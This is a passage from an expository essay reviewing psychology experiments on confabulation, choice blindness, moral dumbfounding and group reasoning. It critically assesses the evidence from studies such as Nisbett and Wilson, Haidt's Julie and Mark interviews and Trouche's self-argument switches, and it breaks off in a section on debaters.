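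Some of these mistakes are hard to explain by Kurzban's claim that ignorance of one's own motives is strategic. A person gains little by hiding why he thought of a detergent, and Nisbett and Wilson chose matters that involved people's pride as little as possible. If people get even these wrong, some of their errors must come from an ordinary limit on self-knowledge. The stockings are a less certain example, because a shopper might not want to admit that she had judged them by their place on a table.

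### Where the reasons come from

Nisbett and Wilson think that a person usually explains her own behaviour as a stranger would, by considering what would plausibly lead someone to act that way rather than by remembering how she decided. A man who is asked why he enjoyed a party may say that he liked the people there because he believes that people generally enjoy parties when they like the guests. He need only check that nobody he strongly dislikes was there. His answer may be correct, since such everyday theories often are.

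An older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier fits this account. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and most then found the answer within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third credited the hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had also shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the useful one. The useless hint looked more like the solution, and all of them said that it had helped and that the useful one had not.

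If people explain their own judgments with shared theories, outsiders who hold the same theories should explain those judgments just as accurately. Nisbett and his colleague Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied whether the file described the applicant as attractive, gave her excellent academic credentials, said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and said she had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers judged how intelligent, likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant was, and then said how much each factor had influenced each judgment. A second group, who never saw the file, predicted how such factors would influence them.

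Nisbett and Bellows measured each factor's real influence by comparing readers whose files included it with readers whose files did not. They then correlated these effects with the readers' reports and the outsiders' predictions. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers follow the same pattern perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. For intelligence, the correlation was 0.94 for the readers' reports and 0.98 for the outsiders' predictions. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about as badly.

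Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a person who correctly explains her own judgment shows self-knowledge only if she explains it more accurately than an outsider who has only a general description of the situation.

That is a sensible standard, but the experiment applied it crudely. Each correlation rests on only five factors and compares averages. Suppose every reader underestimated how much expecting to meet the applicant had made her like the applicant more, but the readers most affected reported a larger effect than the others did. Their average would be as wrong as the outsiders', although each reader knew something about herself that no outsider could. Critics who reanalysed the data found evidence that the readers did have some knowledge of this kind.

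### Split-brain patients

Surgery for severe epilepsy has produced cases in which the person giving an explanation can't have known the cause. Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the large bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. The left hemisphere, which normally produces speech, controls the right hand and receives whatever appears to the right of where a person is looking. The right hemisphere controls the left hand and receives what appears on the left. After the operation, a patient can respond with his left hand to something he can't talk about. *Split-Brain* describes a recorded demonstration in which a patient known as Joe saw the word "Texas" on his left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, though his comments showed that he had no idea why.

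In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga described a patient, P.S., who had extensive language in both hemispheres. Because his right hemisphere could read, the researchers could show it a written command and then ask him aloud why he had obeyed. In an example from *A little history goes a long way*, the command was "stand up". When the experimenter asked why he had stood, he answered, "Oh, I needed to stretch."

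*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes the most famous of these tests. The patient's left hemisphere saw a picture of a chicken claw, and his right hemisphere saw a picture of a snow scene. He then pointed to matching cards, choosing a chicken with his right hand to go with the claw and a shovel with his left hand to go with the snow. When the experimenter asked why, he said that the claw goes with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

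The first half of that answer is true, but the second half is confabulation, even though cleaning out the shed is a good reason to put a shovel with a chicken. Here the experimenter knows what caused one person's particular act, which Nisbett and Wilson could not know about any one shopper. The patient could not have found the cause by thinking harder, because nothing about the snow had reached his speaking hemisphere, but he could have said that he didn't know. In an interview with Big Think, Michael Gazzaniga said that the left hemisphere contains a system that always seems to want to explain our actions and moods after they have occurred.

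Split-brain patients are few, and their brains are unusual. *Reason and less* cautions against likening them to someone who hires the more attractive of two candidates and sincerely cites the candidate's qualifications, because the differences may outweigh the similarities. One difference is that the employer has seen the candidate's face and can ask herself whether it swayed her. The patients show that a person can give a fluent and sincere explanation with no information about the cause, as Kurzban's press secretary does, but they don't show whether people with intact brains often lack that information.

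### Swapped faces

Psychologists spent about a decade comparing people's explanations with outsiders' predictions and could not agree on what the results meant. One of them, Peter White, concluded that refining such tests further would probably be "an empty methodological exercise". *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) quotes him and describes a different approach.

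In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On some trials, the participant picked it up and explained the choice. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead.

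Two people noticed the trick because the experimenter performed it badly. The others noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% counting everything they said in interviews afterwards. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more often than those given two or five seconds. The similarity of the two faces made no difference. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness. When they described such an experiment to the people who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed the swaps.

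Some explanations could only refer to the wrong face, as when a person who had chosen a blonde said he liked the woman's dark hair. A few fitted only the original choice, such as praise for the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph the participant was holding. People explained the swapped faces with as much detail, feeling and confidence as the faces they had chosen. For the 2006 paper, Johansson and colleagues collected reports from another 80 people and encouraged some of them to talk for up to a minute. They compared the wording by computer and found very few differences between explanations of real and swapped choices.

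When the experimenter swapped the faces, many of the reasons people gave changed too, so they must have drawn them at least partly from the photograph in their hands. The experiment shows that dark hair was not the reason for choosing the blonde, but it doesn't show why anyone chose the original face.

Johansson and colleagues consider the more radical possibility that people also confabulate about their real choices, since they explain real and swapped choices in the same way. The similarity doesn't establish this, because true and false statements can sound alike. "She has nice eyes" may be why someone chose one face and an invention when he says it about a face he didn't choose. The question "Why did you choose her?" is also ambiguous. Someone who hears it while holding a photograph may just say what is attractive about the woman in it.

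The choices were trivial, too, and people had no reason to be on their guard. Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if asked to look for them. But the effect also occurs outside the laboratory. In a later experiment by the group, 180 supermarket shoppers chose between two jams and between two teas, then sampled what was supposedly their choice again from a jar that secretly held both varieties. They noticed about a third of the swaps. Experimenters have since made similar swaps with people's arguments and with language models' answers.

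### People who notice and say nothing

Someone who says nothing about a swap may still have noticed it. Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose the more beautiful of two colour photographs on a computer. On some trials, one photograph then appeared alone for five seconds, and participants explained why they had chosen it. In eight of the thirty trials, the photograph shown was the one they had not chosen.

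Participants spoke up after 56% of the swaps. Once the experimenters had told them about the swaps, they looked through all the pairs and identified 84% of the swapped ones, with few false alarms. They could have worked this out afterwards by remembering which photograph they had chosen and which one they had been shown. But 30 of the 41 had mentioned the swaps before being told, when asked whether anything about the experiment was special.

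Ten participants did not mention any swap during the trials. Nine of them later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. Some of the participants who mentioned swaps only occasionally had thought they had pressed the wrong key.

Grassi and colleagues also measured participants' pupils, which widen when a person is surprised. The pupils widened more after a swap than after an ordinary trial, even when the participant said nothing. This effect came mainly from swaps that people later picked out. Swaps that they neither mentioned nor picked out had no reliable effect, so the pupil data don't show that people notice every swap. Only eleven people contributed data on these swaps, though, which makes the comparison weak. In a second experiment, 23 people judged black-and-white faces like those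 in the original studies and again noticed swaps without reporting them.

The participants in 2005 may not have noticed as much. They held a printed photograph, which people don't expect to change. They also faced three swaps instead of eight, and people in the newer experiment became more likely to speak up as it went on. Only 10 of the 41 mentioned the first swap, though 31 picked it out later. On the other hand, Johansson and colleagues let people look back through the photographs only if they said they had noticed something, so they could have missed people who noticed but were reluctant to say so.

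A participant who knows that she chose the other photograph but explains this one anyway is going along with what she takes to be an odd request. Her account isn't sincere, so she isn't confabulating. Her reasons show how easily people can justify a choice on demand, as Mercier and Sperber would expect, but they aren't evidence of how well she knows her own mind. Other participants decided that they liked the second picture just as much, and their reasons may honestly describe a new opinion.

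Whether people report a swap also depends on who is running the experiment. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which they gave participants cues about the experimenter's competence. The less reliable the experimenter seemed, the more often participants reported a swap. People may blame a mismatch on an experimenter who seems incompetent, but doubt themselves when the experimenter seems competent. The cues could have made participants more alert, or just more willing to object. In either case, the 13% of swaps that people noticed in the 2005 study partly reflects how much they trusted the experimenter.

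### What the shoppers were wrong about

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, also criticizes the stocking experiment, arguing that sceptics about introspection have confused the process of deciding with the causes of that process. A shopper may know that she compared the four pairs, that the last pair felt the sheerest and that she therefore chose it. But she doesn't know that it felt the sheerest because she came to it last. On this view, she is ignorant of a cause of her decision, but her introspection of the process of deciding may be sound.

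Nisbett and Wilson make a similar distinction but put the boundary in a different place. They accept that people know their own sensations, plans and evaluations, and deny only that people can observe the processes that produce these. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which things to call processes.

Whether the shopper was rationalizing depends on when she thought of sheerness. If the last pair felt sheerest to her before she chose it, that impression helped cause her choice, and "It was sheerer" is a true account of why she picked it. It doesn't support her conclusion, though, because the stockings were identical. If she thought of sheerness only when the interviewer asked, she was rationalizing. Nisbett and Wilson recorded what people chose and what they said about it afterwards, so their data can't show which happened. Either way, she was wrong to say that position made no difference.

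### Choices that people can explain

People can evidently be wrong about why they did something and not notice, but how often this happens in ordinary life is a separate question. Nisbett and Wilson said they chose situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. They also reported that their own predictions were no better than their subjects' explanations. They were wrong about most of the influences they had expected to matter and many of those they had expected not to. Almost anyone would have found these causes hard to guess. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people are often right when the cause is obvious. If a stranger walks up to a man and hits him, the man will know why he dislikes the stranger.

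In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied more ordinary decisions, in which people weigh several attributes of each option. In three of their five studies, people made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films. Each option had scores on nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute.

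The researchers worked out the real weights from the choices. In the standard model, the value of an option is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x is the option's score on one attribute and each w is the weight a person gives to that attribute. A person who keeps taking the smaller home with the better kitchen must give the kitchen a large weight. With 100 choices, a computer can find the weights that best predict what she chose. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone decides in this way, but only 40% of the participants did. The others used shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute, so Morris and colleagues fitted models of these too.

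They then compared each person's reported weights with the real ones. In the other two studies, they gave the same task to observers, who each saw all of one participant's choices and tried to work out that person's weights and method. Unlike the participants, the observers earned more money for greater accuracy.

| Choices | Average correlation between reported and real weights | The same for observers | Participants who named their whole method correctly |
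|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, the same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | about 0.63 | 35% |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | 0.86 | not tested | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | about 0.32 | 47% |

Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half the people choosing homes used only one attribute and just had to name it. When Morris and colleagues left these people out, the correlations fell only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. People were less accurate about which shortcuts they had used, but they still did much better than the 17% expected from guessing.

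The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation for the weights. Their average guess was 0.44, and senior faculty guessed 0.32.

By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, this is self-knowledge, because the participants did better than outsiders who knew much more than a general description of the situation. But the participants may not have observed themselves deciding. A woman who used to live on a main road knows that she hates traffic, and could report a large weight for it without remembering any of her 100 choices. Morris and colleagues found that observers of similar age and background to the participant did no better than other observers. This counts against the explanation that participants relied on theories shared by people like them, but not against the explanation that they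 relied on knowledge of their own history. Whether the woman observed her decisions or inferred her reasons from her history makes little difference to whether her stated reason is real, because traffic did influence her choices.

Individual accuracy varied widely around these averages, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues measured many traits that might explain the variation, including reasoning ability and how much insight people thought they had into themselves. None significantly predicted accuracy, so people's confidence in their self-knowledge is a poor guide to how much they have.

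The conditions favoured accurate reports, because the experimenters told participants at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices and showed them the attributes that could influence them. The experimenters did not test for influences outside that list, so the findings are consistent with the stocking experiment, and both could be true of the same decision. A tenant may know that she cares more about the kitchen than about the traffic without knowing that she prefers a flat partly because it was the last one she saw.

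## Experiments on moral judgment and the reasons given for it

The people choosing homes had a list of possible reasons in front of them. Psychologists who study moral judgment have instead taken away each reason a person offers, to see whether the person still holds the judgment. If the judgment depended on those reasons, it should weaken without them.

### Julie and Mark

In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) interviewed about thirty students at the University of Virginia. The students judged three stories and received two requests. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the requests were to drink juice after the experimenter had dipped a sterilized cockroach in it and to sign over their souls. The researchers expected people to reason calmly about one of the stories, Kohlberg's Heinz dilemma, and to have strong reactions to the other tasks that they could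 not explain.

In the best-known story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday from college, spend a night in a cabin in France and decide to have sex. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and they keep it secret, which makes them feel closer. The interviewer asked whether this was OK, and 20% of the students said yes.

The interviewer then argued with those who had said no. If a student mentioned birth defects, the interviewer pointed to the contraception. If a student said the pair would be hurt, the interviewer replied that nobody had been. If a student called the act disgusting, the interviewer replied that disgusting acts aren't necessarily wrong. By the end, 32% approved. According to Haidt, many of the others said something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". He calls this state, in which someone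 holds to a moral judgment while admitting to having no reason for it, moral dumbfounding. He took it as evidence that a flash of revulsion produces the judgment and that the reasons come later.

That conclusion follows only if the students believed what the interviewer told them. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, illustrate this with a hypothetical case. Cassie, who eats only dolphin-free tuna, turns down a can from her colleague Bernie because it isn't labeled dolphin-free. Bernie assures her he has checked and this species doesn't swim with dolphins. If she still refuses, she may be unreasonable, but she may also doubt his research or have a rule against taking gifts from colleagues.

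### What the students believed

Royzman and colleagues first gave the story to 24 students and asked them to rate how believable its claims were from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that Julie and Mark would keep their secret (an average rating of 83). They were more doubtful that the pair would never do it again (37), that their relationship would not suffer (25), and that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20). Every student rated at least one of the four claims at 40 or below.

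People find it hard to set aside their beliefs about the world when an experimenter tells them to. In a 1980 study that Royzman and colleagues cite, participants read cases suggesting that risk-takers make either good or bad firefighters. The experimenters then told them that the evidence was worthless, but this had little effect on their later judgments.

Royzman and colleagues next repeated the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved of what Julie and Mark did. These students chose their reasons from a printed list of five kinds of harm and could add their own. A sixth option was for anyone who had no strong reason but just felt that the act was wrong. The interviewer then told them, in a scripted speech, that the act was consensual, private and safe, and that no harm had occurred or would occur. Nobody changed their mind, but the average number of reasons picked from the list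 fell from 2.04 to 0.28. Fifteen of the 21 chose the sixth option, two of them before hearing the speech.

These fifteen students looked dumbfounded. But when the interviewer asked whether they could believe the act would have no bad consequences, all 21 said no. They still had a reason to disapprove but had stopped stating it.

The interview format explains why. A student says that the siblings will be hurt. The interviewer replies that the story rules this out and asks again for her reasons. She could object that the story is unrealistic, but that might seem rude or slow. So she treats the reply as a rule of the exercise and leaves harm out, which makes the sixth option the only one on the page that fits. By choosing it, she in effect tells the interviewer that she has no strong reason *apart from harm*.

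Some students even dropped reasons that the speech had not answered. Many had said that the siblings could have been hurt. Risking harm can be wrong even if no one is hurt, as when a drunk driver gets home safely, but most of these students withdrew the reason. Ten had also said that incest breaks a moral rule, which doesn't depend on whether anyone was harmed, and seven of them went on to choose the sixth option.

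When the interviewer pointed out the contradiction, the students agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume that no harm was done. About a third couldn't explain why they had dropped them. These accounts are plausible, but the students gave them afterwards, as the shoppers did when explaining their choice of stockings. The students' disbelief in the story is better evidence, because they didn't need to know why they had answered as they did to report it.

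In a third experiment, Royzman and colleagues spread the questions over a semester, so that students would be less likely to adjust one answer to fit another. Fifty-three students judged the story. Four weeks later, they said whether they believed the act was harmless, and whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if nobody suffers. Only 14 believed both that Julie and Mark had done no harm and that harmless violations are acceptable, so only they had neither reason to object. Ten of the 14 had approved of the act.

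The researchers interviewed the other four. One woman withdrew her condemnation and another changed her principle. One man said he had meant only that society disapproves. The last man kept his judgment without resolving the contradiction, making him the one dumbfounded person out of 53.

These results undermine the claim that people condemn Julie and Mark without having any reason to, but they don't show whether the reasons produced the condemnation. Royzman and colleagues cite experiments by Kurt Gray and others suggesting that people who see an act as wrong quickly infer that it hurt someone. *Moral judgment as information processing* describes a related effect, in which people's moral judgments bias their view of whether a procedure was just. A student might therefore expect harm because she has already condemned the act, in which case she would be rationalizing even though she was not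 dumbfounded.

Matthew Stanley and colleagues (2019) tested whether one reason, the risk of harm, changes the judgment itself. In their version, Julie and Mark are first cousins. Some participants read about three ways the night could have ended badly, such as the contraception failing or the family finding out. Others read about three neutral ways it could have been different, such as taking place in Switzerland. The first group rated the act more wrong on a scale from 1 to 7 (5.04 versus 4.57). A story about a laboratory assistant who eats flesh from a corpse gave a similar result (6.46 versus 6.11).

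Because participants were randomly assigned to the lists, this is better evidence of causation than a correlation between expecting harm and disapproving would be. The differences are small, though, and the one for Julie and Mark was only just statistically significant. Reading about the risks may also have made people more uneasy, and Haidt's model allows reasons to influence judgment in that way.

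### Endorsing a reason and judging from it

*Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018) points out that for years the direct evidence for dumbfounding came from a single study. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), the psychologist Cillian McHugh and his colleagues repeated the interviews, using four stories. People admitted to having no reason 17% of the time and resorted to declarations such as "It's just wrong" 9% of the time. When participants answered on a computer instead, 20% of a college sample and 16% of an online sample chose the answer admitting they had no reason.

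McHugh, McGann and colleagues then addressed Royzman's argument in *Reasons or rationalizations*, noting that four students in his last experiment had looked dumbfounded until the researchers pointed out their inconsistencies and invited them to revise their answers. That is social pressure too, and it may have removed real cases of dumbfounding.

Their main objection is that people can endorse a reason that had nothing to do with their decision. In their example, John suggests a swim, and Pat says no because getting changed and dried is too much effort. John then remembers that the beach will be crowded because of a surfing competition. Pat replies, "Yeah exactly!" He agrees that the crowd is a reason not to go, but he had already decided before John mentioned it.

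McHugh and colleagues therefore asked people to explain their judgment in their own words right after they judged the story. They counted someone as having a harm or norm reason only if that person both mentioned it in this explanation and endorsed it when answering Royzman's questions. In a stricter version, people who cited harm also had to apply the same principle to other risky activities, such as boxing and rugby. At the end, participants could choose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". The largest of the three studies had 502 participants, and its results depended on which participants the researchers excluded for having a reason.

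| People excluded for having a reason | Number left | Of these, could not think of a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 502 | 88 (18%) |
| Those who endorsed a harm or norm principle when asked | 84 | 9 (11%) |
| Those who endorsed the principle and also mentioned it in their own explanation | 294 | 52 (18%) |
| The same, but those who cited harm also had to apply the principle to other activities | 345 | 69 (20%) |

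One finding strongly supports their objection. Of the 125 people who said there was nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did, 66 had endorsed a principle that should have led them to condemn it. Endorsing a principle therefore seems to be poor evidence that a person's judgment depends on it.

But the new criteria may err in the other direction. Someone whose judgment depends on a reason she cannot put into words will count as having none, although whether such people have reasons is what is in dispute. The boxing question is also crude, because a person can consistently think it wrong for siblings to risk damaging their bond but acceptable for boxers to risk injury. McHugh and colleagues accept that people may have narrower harm principles of this kind. Removing the interviewer doesn't fully solve the conversational problem either, since participants at the computer were still told that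 nobody was harmed and then asked how there could be anything wrong.

### Having a reason and being able to state it

McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, gave the computer task to participants in China and India and to a mostly Middle Eastern and North African sample. About half of the Indian participants, and half of the Chinese participants who saw all four stories, said at least once that an act was wrong but that they could not think of a reason, so dumbfounding is not limited to Western students.

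Besides harmless taboos, the stories included one in which a man pushes someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Of the 181 Indian participants, 26% said that this was wrong but that they could not think of a reason, compared with 18% for Julie and Mark. Yet there is an obvious reason, since the person pushed dies. Perhaps these participants meant that they could not think of a reason strong enough to outweigh five lives. So choosing this answer can't show that a person sees nothing to object to.

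In a preregistered experiment with 1,686 people, *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023) found that an extra mental burden led participants to give fewer reasons and to be dumbfounded more often, but did not change their judgments. Haidt predicted this would happen if intuition produces moral judgments, but it would also happen if people had reasoned their way to their view of incest long ago.

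A judgment can also follow a principle that the person has never put into words. *Our multi system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) discusses evidence that people can state the principles behind some of their moral judgments but not others. For example, many people think it worse to harm someone as a means to an end than to cause the same harm as a side effect, but they often can't name this difference when asked to justify a pair of judgments that depends on it. They find it much easier to explain why causing harm is worse than allowing it. Researchers can detect both principles by changing one feature of a story and seeing whether people's judgments change.

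Someone who fails to give a reason for her moral judgment can't produce one at that moment, under those instructions. This is good reason to doubt that she consciously reasoned her way to the judgment a minute earlier, but weak evidence that nothing in the story she judged supports it, or that she was insensitive to what does. Experiments can test whether a reason or a feeling produced the judgment by changing one or the other.

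### Adding disgust

Thalia Wheatley and Haidt (2005) tried to induce disgust without giving people a reason to condemn an act. They hypnotized highly suggestible students and told them they would feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain ordinary word, "take" for some and "often" for others. The students then read short stories about wrongdoing and judged the acts more harshly when the story contained their word.

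In one story, which involved no wrongdoing, a student council member named Dan picks discussion topics that will appeal to both professors and students. Some of the students who read a version containing the word that triggered their disgust still condemned him, explaining that he seemed to be up to something or was courting popularity. The experimenters knew what had caused the disgust, and the reasons these students gave neither produced their verdict nor supported it. This is about as clear a case of moral rationalization as an experiment can provide. The response was not typical, however, and Dan's average rating stayed near the innocent end of the scale.

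Other researchers induced disgust with bad smells, dirty rooms and unpleasant films. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) combined 50 experiments in which something irrelevant disgusted people before or while they made moral judgments. On average, disgust made the judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations. This means a random person from the disgusted group would judge more harshly than a random person from the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if disgust had no effect. Journals tend to publish positive results more readily than negative ones, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the effect disappeared (−0.01).

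Earlier research had found the largest effects on moral judgment with tastes and smells. Eleven laboratories repeated an experiment in which people drank something bitter, but when Eric Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) combined the results from 1,137 participants, they found no reliable effect.

A passing feeling of disgust therefore seems to have little influence on what people condemn. These experiments don't show whether disgust at incest makes people condemn incest, because the disgust in them came from something else. Among Royzman's 53 students, those who felt more disgust at the story were more likely to condemn the siblings, but disgust no longer predicted condemnation reliably once the researchers accounted for whether students expected the relationship to suffer. That is evidence against disgust as the main cause, but it doesn't rule disgust out, because the sample was small and the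 researchers didn't experimentally control what students felt or believed. Even if disgust matters little, Haidt's model could still be right, since an intuition need not involve disgust.

### Adding an argument and time to think

In the 2000 interviews, students had to answer a stranger's objections on the spot. *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012), by Joseph Paxton, Lyle Ungar and Joshua Greene, includes an experiment in which some participants had to wait and think before responding, while others could respond at once. Participants read a story about consensual incest between adult siblings, then either a strong or a weak argument defending it. The strong argument was that people evolved to find incest disgusting because inbreeding produces unhealthy children, so disgust is no guide to whether the act is wrong when the couple use contraception. The weak argument was that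 the siblings had added to the amount of love in the world.

The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one did, but only when they had the extra time. If people had merely been defending a fixed verdict, the quality of the argument should not have mattered. The strong argument may have worked by making people trust their disgust less, but they would still have been changing their judgment in response to a reason. The experiment doesn't show where their original disapproval came from, so a feeling could have produced it even if reasoning later revised it.

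Another experiment in the same paper has replicated poorly. In the original, participants who first solved puzzles with tempting wrong answers, like the bat-and-ball problem, gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, meaning they more often favoured whatever did the most good overall. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failed attempts to replicate the paper, at least one of them a repeat of this experiment. *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)* describes an unsuccessful attempt in which people who did the puzzles first averaged 3.19 and those who did them afterwards 2.99, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also reports that Paxton and colleagues found the effect again in 2014 with a different dilemma.

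Solving puzzles may make people thoughtful without giving them anything relevant to think about. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) describes research in which thinking about the reasons for their own choices in moral dilemmas made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. This kind of reflection might well strengthen a person's objection to what Julie and Mark did, since incest violates a norm, whereas time spent on Paxton's stronger argument would weaken it.

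## Experiments on arguing alone, in groups and for an assigned side

The students who condemned Julie and Mark had to defend their judgment against an interviewer who countered every reason they gave. Other experimenters have varied who argues back, or have assigned people a conclusion to defend. Their results show when discussion improves people's reasons and how defending a conclusion affects the person defending it.

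### Four cards and a rule

In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle called the selection task. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides facing up show B, L, 3 and 8. The experimenter states a rule, "If a card has a B on one side, it has a 3 on the other", and asks which cards one must turn over to test it. The answer is B and 8, because only a B with some number other than 3 would break the rule. Turning over the 3 is pointless, since the rule allows any letter to go with a 3. About nine people in ten get this wrong, mostly by choosing the B alone or the B and the 3.

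Wason and Jonathan Evans (1975) also used a version with the word "not": "If a card has a B on one side, it does not have a 3 on the other." In this version, the B and the 3 were the right cards to choose, and most people chose them. When asked why, they correctly explained that a B with a 3 would prove the rule false. In the version without "not", people chose much the same cards but explained that a B with a 3 would prove the rule true. Even people who had just given the correct explanation generally failed to apply the same reasoning to the version without "not". Wason and Evans concluded that people choose the cards the rule mentions and then think of a reason that fits.

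But perhaps people really were trying to confirm one rule and refute the other. In 1976 Evans and Wason supplied the conclusion themselves, telling each of four groups that a different answer was correct. The answers were the four most common choices, three of which are wrong. People confidently justified whichever answer they were given and showed little sign of suspecting a mistake, so their reasons clearly depended on the conclusion. However, people who trust an experimenter will look for reasons his answer is right. The experiment therefore shows how easily people can justify a choice of cards they are given, but doesn't show how they choose cards themselves.

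### From one in ten to three in four

David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave the selection task to 143 students. Only 9% of those who worked alone chose the right cards, but 75% of the 20 groups of five or six did. In half of the groups, the members answered alone before they talked, which made little difference to how often the groups succeeded.

A group might succeed just because one member knows the answer and tells the others. If 9% of people can solve the puzzle, the chance that a group of n people includes at least one of them is

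1 − 0.91ⁿ

which is 38% for five people and 43% for six. So even if every such person had persuaded the rest, only about 40% of the groups should have succeeded. The others must have found the answer by talking. This calculation is shaky, though, because the 9% comes from just 32 students. If the true figure were 22%, members who already knew the answer could account for all the groups' success.

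Pressure to conform is a less likely explanation, because most people start with a wrong answer and following the majority would usually have led a group to the wrong cards.

Later research supports the view that the arguments matter. Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier (2014) gave people arguments against their answers to problems of this sort, without indicating how confident the arguer was. Many people switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and hardly anyone switched the other way. The benefit is clearest when one person can prove the answer to another. A group deciding a burglar's prison sentence has no such proof, and its members may simply follow the majority.

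### One's own argument from a stranger

These results suggest that people judge other people's arguments well, but those arguments may also differ in quality from their own. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, removed this difference by adapting the choice-blindness trick to have people judge their own arguments presented as a stranger's.

Participants solved five short logic problems online. In one, they were told that a shop sells apples, among other things, and that none of its apples are organic, and they had to say what follows about its fruit. The correct answer is that some of the fruit is not organic. Suppose Carla answers that none of the fruit is organic, and explains that apples are fruit and no apples here are organic. A few minutes later, she sees the five problems again, each with an answer and explanation attributed to another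 participant, and she may change her answer. On the fourth, the shop problem, the screen falsely shows "some of the fruit is not organic" as her earlier answer, and presents her real answer and explanation as the other participant's. Participants who had answered this problem correctly were shown the most common wrong answer as their own.

The second experiment added a stage at the start, in which people gave a fast, intuitive answer before they wrote an argument for it.

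| | Experiment 1 (237 people) | Experiment 2 (174 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had noticed the switch | 53% | 46% |
| Noticed, among those whose answer was right | 64% | 61% |
| Noticed, among those whose answer was wrong | 41% | 30% |
| Rejected their own argument, among those who did not notice | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer was right | 41% | 43% |
| Rejected it when their answer was wrong | 66% | 69% |

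Trouche and colleagues excluded participants who said they had noticed the change, because people who recognise their own argument aren't judging it as a stranger's. They probably also excluded some who hadn't noticed. Only 32% of the excluded participants in Experiment 1, and 40% in Experiment 2, could say which problem the experimenters had altered, and guessing would be right 20% of the time.

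Leaving out the half of participants who noticed raised the rejection rates only slightly. People with right answers noticed more often, so the remaining half contains too many wrong answers, which people reject more. Weighting right and wrong answers by their proportions among all participants lowers the rejection rates to about 53% and 54%.

A more serious problem is that finding an argument convincing may help people to recognise it. Carla, for example, may be more likely to realise that an explanation is hers if she still agrees with it than if it now strikes her as weak. The experimenters would then have left out mainly people who accept their own arguments. If everyone who noticed would have accepted their own argument, the true rejection rates would be 26% and 30%, the lowest the data allow. So at least a quarter of the participants rejected an argument they had written minutes earlier,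 but "more than half" is true only of those who did not recognise it. Those people may also have cared less about their answers, whereas someone defending her view of the death penalty would recognise her own argument.

The switch also changed which answer Carla thought was hers. If she simply favoured the answer she believed she had given, she would reject the "stranger's" argument however good it was. The overall rejection rate could reflect this bias. But the bias doesn't explain why people rejected their own arguments more often when the answers were wrong than when they were right, so this difference is better evidence that they were judging quality.

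The people who later missed the switch had shown no such judgment when they wrote the arguments. In Experiment 2, they could change their quick answer while arguing for it, and they abandoned 24% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Most of their arguments therefore defended what they had already decided, and writing them did not weed out mistakes. These people did much better when the same arguments seemed to come from someone else, but those who had been wrong had some help, because they now saw the right answer on the screen, labelled as their own.

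### Debaters who came to believe their side

In competitive debating, the organisers announce a motion, assign teams to sides at random and give them 15 minutes to prepare. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions. Because the sides were random, any systematic difference in belief between the two sides must come from the assignment.

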